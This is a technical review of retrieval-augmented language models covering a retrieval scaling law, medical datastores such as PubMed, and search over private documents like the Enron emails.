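A retrieved passage can help a model by giving it new information or by repeating information from its training data. Singh, Yu and colleagues (2026) measured the two effects separately in *To Memorize or to Retrieve*. They trained models with between 30 million and 3 billion parameters on text from DCLM, then built two kinds of datastore from the same source, one with text the model had trained on and one with text it had never seen. They call the gain from retrieving the training text the access benefit, and the additional gain from retrieving unseen text the novelty premium.

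For models with 728 million to 3 billion parameters, retrieving text from the training data gave 72% to 92% of the gain from retrieving unseen text. The extra gain from unseen text was largest for models with little training and mostly shrank towards zero as training went on.

These percentages describe the probability the model assigned to the right answer, not how often it gave that answer. Exact-match scores stayed nearly constant on Natural Questions and SimpleQA, the two most factual tests in the study. The result is therefore good evidence that familiar text helps a model, but weak evidence about recovering rare facts.

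The datastores were also too small to contain many rare facts. They held at most 20 billion tokens, while the full DCLM-Baseline collection has about 4.3 trillion, according to Pouransari and colleagues. If ten pages in the collection state a fact, a random sample of 1 billion tokens has about a 0.2% chance of including any of them. Yet across the study's models and tests, a datastore with one token per model parameter typically gave 91% of the largest gain observed. Much of that gain must come from text on related subjects, since the page with the answer would usually be missing.

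### A scaling law for retrieval

Singh and colleagues summarize their results in one formula. Let n be the model's parameters, d its training tokens and r the tokens in the datastore, all in billions, and let s be the number of training tokens per parameter. The loss L measures how improbable the model finds the right answer, so lower is better:

L = A·n^(−α) + B·d^(−β) + L₀ − C · n^(−δ) · (s/10)^(−ζ) · log(1 + η·r)

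The first three terms describe a model without retrieval:

- **A·n^(−α)** is the part of the loss that shrinks as the model gets larger.
- **B·d^(−β)** is the part that shrinks as the model trains on more text.
- **L₀** is the loss that would remain with unlimited parameters and training.

The rest is the gain from retrieval, a product of four factors:

- **C** sets the overall size of the gain on a given test.
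- **n^(−δ)** makes the gain depend on model size. On Natural Questions δ is 0.60, so a model with a tenth of the parameters gains about four times as much.
- **(s/10)^(−ζ)** makes it depend on training. On Natural Questions ζ is 0.26, so ten times as many training tokens per parameter cut the gain to about 55%.
- **log(1 + η·r)** makes each doubling of the datastore add about the same amount, so a store has to keep doubling to keep helping.

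The formula had an average error of 6.3% when predicting the loss for combinations of model and training that it had not been fitted to. A version in which every model gains equally from a given datastore had an error of 7.0%, so the two extra factors improve the predictions modestly. The last factor is the least certain because the fitting procedure set η to the highest value allowed on all nine tests, so the data can't show how large a datastore must be before it starts to help. The real gains also level off faster than the formula implies. For a model with 1 billion parameters, the formula predicts that a datastore of 1 billion tokens gives 82% of the gain from one of 20 billion.

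Both δ and ζ were positive on seven of the nine tests, so small, lightly trained models gained the most. But when Singh and colleagues fitted the same formula to error rates on six multiple-choice tests, both exponents were negative on all six, so by that measure the gains were greatest for large, well-trained models.

An invented example shows how both can be true. Suppose a small model gives the right answer a probability of 0.1% and the most likely wrong answer 0.2%. Adding a passage on the subject raises these to 1% and 2%. The loss falls sharply, but the model still gives the wrong answer. A larger model starts at 20% and 25%, and the passage changes these to 30% and 20%. The right answer is only one and a half times as likely as before, but the model now gives it.

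Singh and colleagues found the point where the reversal happens by using a measure that lies between loss and accuracy. They rescaled the probabilities of the options to add up to 1, giving each option j a share qⱼ, and computed the Brier loss:

Σ (qⱼ − 1[j is right])²

where the bracket is 1 for the right option and 0 for the others. In the example, the small model's Brier loss stays at 0.89, while the larger model's falls from 0.62 to 0.32. In the real data, the Brier results agreed with the error rates about which models gain more on five of the six tests, while the original loss agreed on only one. The reversal therefore appears as soon as the right answer has to compete with wrong ones. Singh and colleagues don't establish why, but a small model may mostly pick up the topic of a passage, which would favor all the options alike.

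Their largest model had 3 billion parameters, and the accuracy trend doesn't seem to continue far beyond that. Fang and colleagues found that the gain in accuracy shrank with every step from 6.4 to 77.8 billion parameters. CompactDS likewise added 6.8 points to Llama 3.1 8B but only 2.4 to Llama 3.3 70B. A model may need to reach a certain size to use a passage well, and a much larger one may answer so many questions from its training data that it seldom needs a passage. The tests differ too much to show at what model size the gain peaks.

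### Medical questions

Medicine is a good field for comparing specialized and general datastores because it has its own public database, PubMed, with millions of research abstracts. *MRAG* (Li and Zhu, 2026) gave GPT-3.5 passages from different sources and tested it on MedQA and two other question sets. The questions in PubMedQA are about the findings of published studies, and those in DRKG are about how a drug and a disease are related.

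| Datastore | PubMedQA | MedQA | DRKG |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.7% | 61.5% | – |
| Wikipedia | 57.4% | 63.6% | 31.9% |
| Open web | 60.2% | 66.3% | 33.8% |
| Medical corpus | 68.5% | 67.0% | 35.5% |
| Medical corpus and Wikipedia | 68.7% | 67.3% | 35.4% |

The medical corpus beat Wikipedia on all three tests, by 11 points on PubMedQA and by about 3.5 on the other two. Adding Wikipedia to it made little difference. The large gap on PubMedQA resembles the tie on Natural Questions in that the best datastore for each test was the one its questions came from. An older study, *Benchmarking Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Medicine* (2024), found that PubMed was its only individual collection that helped on every test.

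Stronger models gained less from retrieval. With retrieval, GPT-4o's score rose from 86.5% to 89.3% on MedQA but fell from 93.1% to 92.5% on the medical part of MMLU.

Nourbakhsh, Slavin and colleagues (2026), in *When Retrieval Doesn't Help*, are more skeptical. They tested five open models with 7 to 72 billion parameters on ten sets of medical questions, retrieving from PubMed, textbooks, Yahoo Answers, and a collection of patients' questions with doctors' replies. Retrieval usually changed the average score by only a point or two, and the expert sources did little better than the popular ones. The clearest gain came from using PubMed for BioASQ, whose questions experts wrote from PubMed papers. Llama 3.1 8B's score rose from 21.7 to 27.4, though the test had only 80 questions. On the multiple-choice tests, every source lowered that model's average, and PubMed lowered it from 82.8% to 80.9%.

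Nourbakhsh and colleagues conclude that the models make poor use of the evidence they receive. That may be right, but their open-ended results support it only weakly. They scored those answers with ROUGE-L, which measures how many words an answer shares, in order, with a reference answer. A correct reply in different words gets a low score, especially when the reference is one doctor's reply to one patient. Their multiple-choice results are also hard to compare with Li and Zhu's. On MedQA without retrieval, Nourbakhsh and colleagues report 83.8% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model, while Li and Zhu report 54.1% for a 70-billion-parameter one. The two studies must have prompted or scored the models very differently.

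A medical datastore can also be wrong for a particular test. In *Taking the PULSE of Medical Reasoning* (2026), the model scored 51.4% without retrieval on questions from the medical journal JAMA, and every retrieval method that searched a collection of medical textbooks scored lower. Searching StatPearls, a medical reference collection, helped on MedQA when the system searched selectively. The questions and search method also differed, so the difference in results can't be attributed to the datastore alone.

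PubMed is valuable partly because it covers more facts. *LABEL* (2026) looked for known facts about drugs in each drug's Wikipedia article and in up to 40 PubMed abstracts about it. Adding the abstracts reduced the share of facts not found by 7.4 percentage points. The reduction was 5.8 points when the search used only the drug's name, so a datastore's coverage depends partly on how its builders search for documents.

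### Private documents

A language model usually can't answer questions about a company's internal files from memory, and search tools seem to work less well on such documents. *CustomIR* (2025) compares two search models on Wikipedia passages and on emails from the energy company Enron, which stand in for private data. The top ten results contained about 92% of the relevant passages on Wikipedia, but on the emails they contained 52% with one model and 55% with the other. The top hundred results for the emails still contained less than 80%.

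*CustomIR* attributes the gap to the search models' training on text like Wikipedia. That is plausible, but emails are also short, informal and repetitive, which would make them hard to search anyway. Investigators published these emails two decades ago and the Pile includes them, so truly private files could be even harder to search. *EnterpriseRAG-Bench* (2026), which uses synthetic company documents, also concludes that good results on public benchmarks may not carry over.

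Instead of retrieving documents, one can train the model on them. *Data Quality over Capacity* (2026) does this with adapters, small sets of extra weights added to an existing model. With 15 documents, the adapted model answered 78.9% of questions correctly closed-book. The original model answered only 65.6% correctly, even with the right passage in the prompt. BM25 ranked that passage first for only 53% of questions and in the top five for 86%. In an earlier version of this test, retrieval scored nearly 100%, but only because the program had inserted the answer into the prompt for the model to copy.

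The adapter's advantage may not last as a collection grows. On questions that test recall of the documents, the score was 76.3% with 15 documents and 68.4% with about seven times as many, even after the researchers improved the training data. Larger collections also needed larger adapters. A company with a million documents would probably still have to search them.
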